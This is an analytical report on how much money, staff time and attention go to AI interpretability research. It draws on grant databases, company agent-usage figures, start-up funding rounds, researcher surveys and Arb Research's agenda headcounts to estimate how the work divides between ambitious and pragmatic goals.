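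Estimates differ even on how much the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gives. Transformer, a news outlet that Open Philanthropy funds, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the foundation gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The foundation's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety that year, and the foundation itself has put the figure at about $50 million. Interpretability grants of $2.5 million would be 21% of the lowest figure and 5% of the highest.

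### Whether money and attention move years apart

If funders follow researchers after a delay, a low grant total might only mean that the money hasn't arrived yet. A July 2026 dataset tracing the genealogy of the AI safety field seems to support this. It covers 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to mid-2026. Its compiler concludes that money and research attention rarely arrive together, and one tends to follow the other by years.

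Interpretability is the most extreme example of attention exceeding grant funding. The dataset includes only $1.04 million in interpretability grants. The compiler measures attention by counting preprints that match search terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", and that count rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. (The match with the AI Safety Research Tracker's total is a coincidence.) The compiler calculates that interpretability gets about 37 times as much attention as its grants would predict.

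The prediction is based on the field's average number of papers per dollar. If the average is 30 papers per $1 million in grants, a direction with $1 million should have 30 papers. If it has 1,110, its attention is 37 times the prediction.

This calculation can't show a delay because it uses totals for the whole period. If one direction received $10 million in 2016 and produced 300 papers in 2024, while another received $10 million and produced 300 papers all in 2020, their ratios would be identical despite the first direction's eight-year gap. The claim about years rests instead on comparing charts of annual grants and annual papers. That comparison can suggest a delay, but the compiler doesn't calculate its length for each direction or test whether it could be due to chance.

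There are also very few grants to compare. The dataset lists 79, or about four per direction on average, while Trace has more than 4,500. The dataset also records Timaeus's first funding as seed money, separately from grants. The tally above includes about two and a half times as much interpretability funding as the dataset, and using that amount would reduce the ratio from 37 to about 15.

Broad grants could reduce the ratio further. The dataset lists $326 million under field-building, which includes training programmes and funds that support many kinds of research. If just 1% of that paid for interpretability, the field's total would rise from $1.04 million to $4.3 million and the ratio would fall to about 9. Companies also pay for a lot of interpretability research, and their papers count as attention although the salaries they pay don't count as grants. The apparent shortage of money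 may therefore mostly reflect how few grants mention "interpretability" in their descriptions.

The grant dates can also mislead. The dataset has no grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. But $36.5 million of this is a five-year Canadian government budget and $19.7 million is a four-year Australian one. Recording such budgets when governments announce them makes the money seem to arrive all at once, even if the governments spend it gradually.

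Papers would also trail money even if funders and researchers became interested at the same time, because a two-year grant from January 2024 might lead to a paper in late 2025. Searches also miss papers written before a subject got its name, which makes researchers' interest seem to start later than it did. A proper test would compare annual spending with papers from one, two and three years earlier and later to see which matched most closely. For interpretability, that would require a much more complete list of grants, including when recipients spent the money.

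## Spending by AI companies and investors

AI companies' spending on their own interpretability researchers may well exceed all the grants for interpretability, but it is the least visible funding in the field. Either the funder or the recipient may publish a record of a grant. Companies don't publish budgets by research team, so outsiders see at most a total for the whole business.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* reports that Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 was £1.3 billion, but that this excludes most of its actual spending, such as the computing power for its Gemini models. Anthropic's web page for its interpretability team describes the team's aims and links to 35 articles, but gives no headcount or budget.

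### Safety staff at the large companies

The *Shallow Review* gives upper limits for the share of staff who work on safety at each large company: 5% at Anthropic, 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2% at Meta and 1% at xAI.

Interpretability is only part of safety work. The review lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including one that tests models for dangerous abilities and one that studies model welfare. If less than 5% of a company's 3,000 employees work on safety, it has fewer than 150 safety staff. If a fifth of them work on interpretability, that is fewer than 30 researchers.

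Counting only the team called "interpretability" could miss some interpretability researchers. For example, Jack Lindsey leads Anthropic's "model psychiatry" team and is also the first author of a well-known study of the computations inside a Claude model.

The limits are also of little use for comparing the companies. A company with a limit of 5% could have a true share of 2%, and a much larger company can have more safety staff despite a smaller share. Hiring a lot of salespeople also lowers a company's share, even if its safety teams stay the same size.

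### What AI agents cost

Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their work to agents, AI systems that can write code or run experiments with little supervision. The agents need expensive computing power, so pay is no longer the only obvious cost of a researcher.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put it at $2,400 a day for October. Both figures use list prices, which an outside customer would pay for the same usage.

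At $2,400 a day, the yearly figure is $600,000 for 250 working days, or $876,000 if the daily average includes weekends. Neither figure is specific to interpretability. In its September report, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI's interpretability staff may use more or less than the median.

The median researcher hasn't used $600,000 of AI over a full year, because use has grown so fast. October's use was about $50,000 for the median researcher, which comes to $600,000 a year at that rate. But use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, and Emberson found the same pace in a separate analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If use had doubled every month for a year, the 11 months before October would together have cost about another $50,000, for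 a total of about $100,000. If the same growth continued for another year, $600,000 would be far too low for that year.

A researcher's $2,400 of AI at list prices probably costs OpenAI less than that to supply, because the company runs its own models. But chips that serve researchers can't serve paying customers at the same time. If customers would have bought that capacity, the list price is a fair measure of what OpenAI gave up.

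The median also doesn't reflect the heaviest users, who use up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Even if everyone in the bottom half had used nothing, and everyone between the median and the top tenth had used only $600, the average would have been $940, over 50% more than the median. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers therefore underestimates the total.

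### A low and a high estimate

An outsider can estimate what the companies spend on interpretability by multiplying the number of researchers by the cost per researcher, including computing. The table does this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Every input is an assumption rather than a figure from a company's accounts. The last column starts from the low case and raises one input at a time to its high value.

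| Assumption | Low case | High case | Total if only this input is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers (FTEs) | 40 | 80 | $56 million |
| Pay and overheads per researcher | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $68 million |
| AI agents per researcher | $100,000 | $600,000 | $48 million |
| Computing for experiments per researcher | $100,000 | $3 million | $144 million |
| Total per year | $28 million | $408 million | |

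The inputs are rough for different reasons:

- The low number of researchers is about half of the 85 safety FTEs that McAleese's table gives the three companies. The high number doubles it, since several commenters thought his counts too low and the teams have had time to grow.
- Pay includes shares in the company as well as salary. The range is a guess, and a few star researchers could cost much more.
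- The figures for agents are the two calculated above from OpenAI's median, a year of monthly doubling and a year at October's rate. They assume that interpretability researchers at all three companies resemble the typical OpenAI researcher.
- Experiments cover the computing that researchers use directly, for instance to train SAEs. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, $100,000 keeps about six chips running all year and $3 million keeps about 170 running.

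The high total is nearly 15 times the low one, and computing for experiments affects the range most. Raising it alone to its high value adds $116 million to the low case, while doubling the number of researchers adds only $28 million. Cutting it to its low value takes $232 million off the high case, while halving the number of researchers takes off $204 million.

The higher figures for experiments have some support. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. That covers the whole company, so interpretability's share could still be tiny. Computing needs also differ a lot between interpretability projects. The steering vector that Anthropic used in its audit of Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, whereas training SAEs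 on a large model can take a great deal of computing.

Even the low case is about 11 times the $2.55 million in identifiable interpretability grants, which were made over several years. It is also slightly more than the $24.2 million that results from counting a fifth of Resolution's base grant. The grant tally is incomplete, so this comparison doesn't prove that companies outspend donors on interpretability, but it would take a lot of missing grants to reverse it.

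### Why headcount is a poorer guide than it was

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher in the November report.

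Headcounts don't reflect differences in AI use. Suppose an interpretability team at a company and a university group each have ten people. At October's median, the company team would use $6 million of AI a year at list prices, more than twice the $2.55 million total for grants. The university group might have a few thousand dollars for AI. A table like McAleese's would list both as ten FTEs, and the company's entry would be the same in 2026 as in 2024 even if its AI use had changed.

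Counting agent hours as human hours would be a worse mistake, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that six people with agents produce about as much as ten without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. If 5.7 agent workdays were worth 5.7 human ones, the gain would be 570%.

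The survey answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade. The people OpenAI interviewed also complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop", and said humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic instead measures the change by how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. It estimates that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

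All these measures cover AI research in general, and interpretability could have changed more or less than AI research as a whole. Agents may also help with some interpretability work more than other work. They may be better at tasks with a score to improve, such as training a probe, than at deciding what would count as an explanation. If so, they could shift effort towards pragmatic work without anyone changing jobs, and the shift would not show up in a count of people.

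### Goodfire's funding

Funding for start-ups is easier to track than funding for teams inside large companies, because start-ups usually announce the money they raise. Goodfire, Eric Ho's company, is the largest interpretability start-up in McAleese's table.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reported a $50 million round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the other investors. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire, announced the deal in April 2025. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported a further $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

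The two rounds total $200 million. The valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors paid for their share, not money that Goodfire received.

The $200 million isn't annual spending either, because a start-up raises money every year or two and spends it over a longer period. If Goodfire's 29 FTEs in McAleese's table each cost $700,000 a year, as in the low case above, the company would spend about $20 million a year and the two rounds would last almost ten years. Goodfire says it is growing quickly, so the money will probably run out much sooner, but how soon can't be determined from the size of the rounds.

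Not all of the money pays for research, either. The first round was partly for Ember, a product that lets customers examine and alter the inside of a model. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Goodfire* that the second will pay for research, the next version of the company's main product and expansion. Goodfire's customers and partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

Some of the research also has aims other than AI safety. Goodfire examined a biological model from the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. This is interpretability, since it explains what a model learned, but it is hard to call AI safety. Other projects, such as tools that monitor a model while it is in use, are closer to safety. Goodfire says it is still investing in basic interpretability research, so it would be wrong to leave out its spending altogether.

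If Goodfire spends the $200 million evenly over four years, puts half into research, and devotes a third of that research to scientific discovery, about $17 million a year pays for other interpretability research. If it spends the money over two years, the figure is about $33 million a year. Both estimates depend on proportions that Goodfire hasn't published.

Adding the rounds to grants hides these differences. The $150 million from 2026 and the $24.2 million tally of grants add up to about $174 million, 86% of it from investors in a single start-up, Goodfire. Those investors buy shares because they expect a return, and a university group with an idea that no customer would pay for can't apply for any of the $150 million. The combined total could therefore mislead a foundation into concluding that interpretability has plenty of money.

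The sum would also mix different kinds of payment. Anthropic's 2025 investment is part of Goodfire's $50 million, so also including it in Anthropic's interpretability spending would count it twice. Customer payments to Goodfire can fund research without appearing in any funding round. To compare Goodfire with a team at Anthropic or a grant-funded group, an analyst needs to know how much each spent on interpretability research in the same year, regardless of where the money came from.

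## What researchers say in surveys and joint reviews

Analysts can ask researchers for their views, since headcounts, paper counts and budgets don't show what one more interpretability researcher would achieve. Surveys ask individuals what they work on or value, and can compare research areas by score. Joint reviews, written by researchers from many organisations, list problems worth solving and explain them in more detail, but rarely rank them.

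### A survey about extra money

In *Expert Survey*, published by the think tank IAPS, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked which areas of AI reliability and security research deserve more funding. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 (10%) took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

The survey covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories they knew about, then said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area:

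- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's promise, and left out 29 areas with too few ratings. The table shows where the main interpretability areas ranked among the remaining 76.

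| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Changing pretraining to make models more interpretable | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't say) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
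| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |
| Interpretability foundations (how models represent concepts) | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The tractability question is unusually useful because it is about additional money, so it comes close to a question about marginal value. The results seem to favour pragmatic interpretability, because applying the methods ranks far above analysing features and circuits.

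But the areas don't correspond exactly to the two approaches. "Validating and applying" includes developing rigorous tests of interpretability methods, which Gao also wants for ambitious work. One of the two examples O'Brien and colleagues give for this area is a circuit analysis, the 2022 study of how a small language model picks the right name. "Feature and circuit analysis" also includes steering, which Anthropic used in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. Respondents saw only short descriptions of the areas, without the examples, so they may have had quite different projects in mind.

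The seven people who rated feature and circuit analysis also disagreed sharply about its importance, which its low rank doesn't show. Their average rating of 3.43 is between "neutral" and "agree", but only two sets of answers fit the published average and variance, and neither includes a "neutral". Either five people agreed that the area was important and two strongly disagreed, or four agreed and three disagreed. For "validating and applying", by contrast, seven of the eight raters must have agreed and one been neutral.

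With so few raters, one person's scores can change an area's rank considerably. If one rater had scored feature and circuit analysis three points higher on both questions, it would have ranked 35th instead of 60th. If another had scored "validating and applying" three points lower on both, that area would have ranked 33rd instead of 13th. Together, these changes would have almost eliminated the gap between the two areas.

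Comparisons within the interpretability category are still more reliable than comparisons with other subjects. Anyone who chose the category saw all its areas, so mostly the same people probably rated them. Different people, who may have been more generous, rated the tests for dangerous capabilities that did best in the survey. Detecting hidden capabilities, for example, had 16 raters, more than any other area, and came sixth, but it would drop to 31st if its average on each question were half a point lower. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

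The ranking also depends on the budget and timeframe set in the survey question. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that $10 million over two years puts long-term research at a disadvantage, and they suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting many years. This disadvantage may explain why latent knowledge ranked only 39th despite its high importance score. But it can't fully explain the low ranking of feature and circuit analysis, which also scored low on importance, and the importance question set no time limit.

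The scores are also a poor guide to how much money each area should get. Two areas can both score 5 for importance because people are equally confident that each would "significantly" reduce risk, even if they expect one to prevent ten times as much harm as the other.

### What researchers liked in 2024

Surveys from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of the argument over pragmatic work. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that alignment researchers considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising of the research directions they were asked about, and theoretical approaches the least promising.

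About 125 researchers took the survey, nearly all of whom found it through a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the post. This matters if researchers who favour interpretability were more likely to answer. Suppose 100 of 500 alignment researchers like interpretability best. If 40% of those 100 answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, a third of the 120 responses will favour interpretability, even though only a fifth of the researchers do.

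The same respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track, and they didn't think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. This is compatible with their enthusiasm for interpretability, because average and marginal value can differ.

Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. They warn that the two areas may be a "local optimum", better than similar alternatives but not the best strategy overall. AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so it has a stake in this interpretation.

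Respondents were also good at predicting which research directions their colleagues would find promising. This weakly supports the DeepMind team's impression that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven work, since insiders seem to know each other's tastes. But the survey asked about broad directions rather than kinds of interpretability, and people don't always work on what they like. Respondents also misjudged some of their colleagues' other opinions. They thought most of the community expected AGI within five years, when most did not.

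Interviews from the same period gave broadly similar results. The research directions that most excited interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were mechanistic interpretability, evaluations that don't look inside the model, and governance. There were only 17 interviewees, and *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* warns that they are not a representative sample. Not everyone discussed every topic, so if five interviewees mentioned an area, the other twelve didn't necessarily reject it.

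### Important, but compared with what?

Alongside their citation analysis, Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey that reached people outside the AI safety community. They advertised it on social media, on mailing lists and in their own networks from March to June 2024, and 138 people in language research and industry replied. Of these, 61% did not work on interpretability and analysis. The other 39% is not a reliable estimate of the share in the field as a whole, because people who work on a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

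Of the 138 respondents, 133 said interpretability and analysis work was important. Most also agreed that progress in language research over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. One respondent objected that the questions were about whether the research was useful at all, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. Respondents could call the work important whether they wanted more interpretability funding or less.

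The questions about other subfields are a little more informative. Of the respondents, 72% said interpretability and analysis was very important for research on bias, and 63% said the same for research on reasoning. But 31% said it wasn't important for engineering large language models. This suggests some subfields benefit more than others, though the survey can't show whether the benefits justify the cost.

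People who worked on interpretability and analysis rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did, which is surprising if researchers tend to promote their own subject. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists know the field better, or that they judge it by its average paper while outsiders see mostly the famous ones. Either explanation would make specialists better judges of typical work in the field. However, neither group was very senior, as 41% of all respondents were PhD students and only five were full professors.

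Respondents also described what was missing, and a quarter of the answers mentioned a lack of big-picture, unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the research wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and didn't lead to action. The first complaint supports more ambitious work and the others support more pragmatic work, so a summary could make the survey seem to favor either side by reporting only some of them. Some respondents rejected usefulness as a standard and valued the research as science.

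### Surveys in 2026

Newer surveys don't settle the matter either. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked the public and a panel of 14 alignment researchers about several disputed claims, including that understanding how language models learn is underrated relative to work on instilling specific behaviours. This wording is better than "is it important?" because it forces a comparison, but "underrated" could mean that the research gets too little money, too few people or too little respect. The panel includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, so it isn't a panel of interpretability specialists.

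One commenter complained that people could answer some questions with anything from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on how they defined the terms. Jonah Woodward replied that more precise questions might make the polls less accessible. A survey of interpretability would face the same problem, since terms such as "mechanistic" have several meanings.

Another survey asked attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk to pick, from 14 options, up to three areas where the field most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, well behind advocacy and policy. Someone who thinks interpretability deserves a larger share of technical research could still prefer to spend the next dollar on policy. The 59 respondents were an invited group with similar concerns, and a critic of the survey pointed out that some may have asked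 for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't fix unclear questions or bias in who responds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a variety of issues. Even a sample that large can't show how researchers would divide interpretability funding unless the survey asks them to divide it. A better question would have each respondent assign 100 imaginary researchers to different kinds of interpretability work. Asking separately how many hours respondents spent on each kind last month would give an estimate of how the work is currently divided.

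### A review with 29 authors

Joint reviews avoid some of these problems because their authors have room to explain what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has 29 authors from 19 organisations, including seven universities. It lists six authors at Apollo Research, three at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI.

The review's authors include people from six of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's headcount, and those six account for 96 of his 122 FTEs. Apollo Research combined the authors' views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, but according to the review, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

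Sharkey and colleagues divide the problems into three groups:

- Methods and foundations take up about 17 pages. The problems include how to break a network into meaningful parts, work out what each part does and check whether the explanation is right. Individual neurons are often poor units, for example, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.
- Applications get about nine pages. They include monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, controlling their behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations and learning about the world from what they know.
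- Social questions get about three pages, covering how to turn technical progress into tools for AI policy, along with other social and philosophical problems.

Methods therefore take up 59% of these 29 pages, applications 31% and social questions 10%. These shares don't measure the split between ambitious and pragmatic work, because the methods pages include probes, which can serve as simple alarms, and the applications pages include predicting behaviour in new situations, which may require deep understanding of the model.

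### Why pages are a poor measure of effort

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 literature review of the field by Barez and colleagues, has 27 authors. Only two of them, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, also worked on *Open Problems*.

| | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| Authors | 29 | 27 |
| McAleese's ten interpretability organisations represented | 6 | 1 |
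| Pages on methods | About 17 | About 71 |
| Pages on applications | About 9 | About 11 |

Methods get about twice as much space as applications in the first review and more than six times as much in the second. This difference more likely reflects the reviews' different aims than a change in researchers' effort. Sharkey and colleagues describe their review as forward-looking, while Barez and colleagues explain existing methods in detail, including about nine pages on SAEs and their variants. A change in effort would mean that the field had moved sharply away from applications in less than two years, even though the DeepMind team was urging researchers to do more practical work.

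The space each topic gets in the newer review is an equally poor guide to how many people work on it. Barez and colleagues spend about three pages on introspective interpretability, in which models explain themselves, and roughly a page or less each on the pragmatic and ambitious orientations. Introspection gets more space because it is new and controversial and so needs more explanation, and because those pages include concerns about it and ways to check what models report about themselves.

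The space a review gives a topic also doesn't predict how much a funder will spend on it, even when that funder commissioned the review. *Open Problems* has about four pages on sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, but Schmidt Sciences' 2026 pilot excluded work on SAE training for its own sake. Schmidt Sciences may have thought that other funders were already paying for SAE research, or it may have changed its mind about SAEs after the review came out.

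The choice of authors also affects how much space a review gives each problem. Authors usually invite people they know and respect, who then write about the problems they understand. If a review of probes and circuits has 20 authors who work on circuits and five who work on probes, circuits may get four times as much space even if the field is evenly split. Adding organisations helps only if they bring different views, so nineteen organisations whose researchers trained together could produce a narrower list of problems than five that disagree.

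Reviews of AI safety as a whole are even harder to use in this way. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research by purpose, under headings such as system evaluations and verification. A probe for deception could belong under either heading, so readers would have to piece together interpretability's share from several sections. Neither type of review replaces Arb Research's estimates of how many people work on each agenda.

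### Using the lists to find neglected problems

Problem lists are more useful as checklists. An analyst can look for people, papers and grants devoted to each problem in *Open Problems* and mark the problems that have few or none. For instance, *Open Problems* has a short section on how people interact with a model's internals. If nobody in a headcount works on that and no recent grant mentions it, a funder has a specific gap to investigate, regardless of the section's length.

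The problem may be neglected because it is unfashionable, because it needs skills that interpretability researchers lack, or because good researchers have tried it and given up. If it needs other skills, a problem list can help to attract outsiders. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses three open problems from the literature to show what philosophers could contribute. If good researchers have given up on the problem, the small number of people working on it is not a reason to fund it.

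A problem that keeps appearing in different sources is a better candidate than one that appears in a single review. The best example is how to check whether an interpretability method works:

- Sharkey and colleagues make validation one of the three steps in reverse-engineering a network.
- Barez and colleagues list evaluation among their open problems and spend about eight pages on a framework for it.
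- In the IAPS survey, validating and applying methods did better than any other area in the interpretability category.
- In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 10% of the answers about what was missing mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods.

These sources aren't fully independent. Geva is an author of both reviews and of the paper by Mosbach and colleagues, and David Bau, an author of *Open Problems*, answered that paper's survey. Still, the two surveys' respondents came from different communities, and both ambitious and pragmatic researchers need to know whether their methods work. The agreement is good evidence that validation is a real problem. Showing that it is neglected would also require counting the people already working on it.

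The most neglected problems are the easiest to leave out of a checklist or joint review, because an area with no researchers has nobody to suggest it. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of 105 areas after consulting about 15 experts, but their respondents suggested 16 more.

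## How the work divides between ambitious and pragmatic goals

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* comes closest to directly measuring the split between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. In it, Arb Research divides technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and gives many of them a range of FTEs. Fourteen agendas are under "white-box safety", the review's name for interpretability. One of them is "pragmatic interpretability", with 30 to 60 FTEs.

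That range is too low for pragmatic work as a whole, because several other agendas, such as the one on lie detectors, also have practical aims. Sorting all 14 agendas by goal gives about equal estimates of the number of people doing ambitious and pragmatic work at the end of 2025. But the ranges are so wide that either could have had twice as many people as the other.

### How Arb Research made the estimates

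The review covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Arb's team used only public information, mostly papers and blog posts. They collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter them and suggest which research agenda each belonged to, then went through the results by hand. The review includes about 800 of the links. The team spent about two hours on each entry and admits that it specialises in almost none of the subjects. Ten friends in AI safety read the draft, and Arb asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

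Two hours is enough to find an agenda's best-known papers and people, but not to find out how a hundred researchers divide their time. Arb explains in detail how it collected links but not how it arrived at its FTE ranges, so the ranges, such as 20 to 100 for activation engineering, are best treated as informed guesses.

Some errors also got past the reviewers. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry, which isn't in the white-box part, gave three of its outputs titles that didn't exist, though the links were correct. The entry now has the real titles.

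The 2023 and 2024 editions do not reliably show how the split has changed, because Arb redrew its categories in 2025. It replaced a main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box and white-box work, and added agendas, including one on the geometry of representations. An agenda could therefore appear to grow or shrink between editions just because Arb classified the work differently.

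The number of links is also a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have produced only 360 links in 2025. Arb says it also searched harder, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Sorting the 14 agendas

The table sorts the agendas by the aim that Arb gives for each:

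- An agenda is ambitious if researchers want to explain how a model works by breaking it into parts or matching it to an algorithm.
- It is pragmatic if they want to detect, extract or change something specific, such as a lie, so that success means having a tool that works.
- It is unclear if it fits both descriptions or neither.

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | FTEs | Outputs listed | Group |
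|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's circuits and what each one computes | 100–200 | 33 | Ambitious |
| Sparse coding | Split internal activity into separate features, mainly with SAEs | 50–100 | 44 | Ambitious |
| Causal abstractions | Show that a network carries out a particular algorithm | 10–30 | 3 | Ambitious |
| Monitoring concepts | Find the internal patterns for concepts such as deception and watch for them | 50–100 | 11 | Pragmatic |
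| Activation engineering | Change internal activity to steer behaviour | 20–100 | 15 | Pragmatic |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 3 | Pragmatic |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 | Pragmatic |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 | 11 | Pragmatic |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 | 12 | Unclear |
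| Other interpretability | Work that doesn't fit elsewhere | 30–60 | 19 | Unclear |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Explain how structure forms during training | 10–50 | 14 | Unclear |
| Representation structure and geometry | Look for simple patterns in how models represent things | 10–50 | 13 | Unclear |
| Model diffing | Find what further training changed inside a model | 10–30 | 9 | Unclear |
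| Human inductive biases | Compare how people and AI systems learn | 4 | 6 | Unclear |
| Total | | 384–934 | 202 | |

Some of this work was hard to classify. Data attribution has practical uses, such as finding the training examples that made a model biased, but it explains behaviour by the training data rather than by the model's internals. Model diffing could go in either group, because researchers can use the same comparison to help explain everything that training changed or just to check for one dangerous change.

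Even the low total of 384 FTEs is more than three times the 122 in McAleese's headcount. Arb's agendas include many academics whom a list of safety organisations would miss. Arb may also count some people more than once. Neel Nanda, for example, is named under five of the 14 agendas. If Arb counted the average researcher twice, the true total would be between 192 and 467.

Adding up the groups gives this split:

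| Group | FTEs | Share with every range at its low end | Share with every range at its high end | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 160–330 | 42% | 35% | 40% |
| Pragmatic | 130–350 | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Unclear | 94–254 | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Taking the midpoint of every range gives 245 FTEs working on ambitious goals, 240 on pragmatic goals and 174 whose goals are unclear. The ranges are too wide for the difference of five between the first two to be meaningful.

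The shares vary much more if the groups' true figures are at opposite ends of their ranges. Ambitious work is 21% of the total if its figures are at the low end and all the others are at the high end, and 60% if the reverse is true. Pragmatic work ranges from 18% to 58% by the same calculation.

Those extremes are unlikely, because Arb would have to have overestimated every agenda in one group and underestimated every agenda in the others. If the errors for different agendas were independent, they would partly cancel. Taking half the width of each range as its typical error, and combining the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 245 ± 57 for ambitious work and 240 ± 54 for pragmatic work.

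But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same team used the same kinds of sources throughout. If Arb missed unpublished company research, for instance, it probably missed some in most agendas. That would make the total too low but affect the shares less.

The DeepMind team has the impression that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven science over pragmatic work. A pragmatic share of 34% to 37% in the tally fits that impression, but a share of 58% would contradict it. The unclear group is only about a quarter of the total, so curiosity-driven science can be in the majority only if many of the people working on circuits and SAEs are also motivated mainly by curiosity. They may well be, but the agendas don't show why people chose their projects.

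### How much depends on the labels

Going by the agendas' names alone would give a very different answer. Reverse engineering has 100 to 200 FTEs and pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60, so ambitious work would seem more than three times as large. Pragmatic work would be only 6% to 8% of the white-box total. Most of the difference comes from probes and steering, which the review lists as separate agendas, although the DeepMind team considers them typical pragmatic tools.

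Sparse coding is the hardest agenda to classify. Arb says it aims first to find a principled way to break a model's activity into basic components, which is an ambitious goal, and then to use those components to identify misbehaviour, which is a pragmatic one. At least four of the agenda's 44 outputs are about using SAEs to remove or steer particular concepts. Moving the whole agenda to the pragmatic group would change the midpoints from 245 ambitious and 240 pragmatic to 170 and 315. Moving half of it would change them to about 208 and 278.

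Some errors also go in the other direction. For example, one paper listed under reverse engineering is about building AI agents that audit models for alignment problems, which is closer to pragmatic work.

The review's other labels don't settle these cases. Arb marks many agendas with a "target case", meaning how hard making AI safe would have to be for the agenda to matter. This label doesn't clearly separate ambitious from pragmatic work, though one might expect ambitious work to aim at the worst case and pragmatic work at easier ones. Reverse engineering and extracting latent knowledge both aim at the worst case, while sparse coding aims at the average case.

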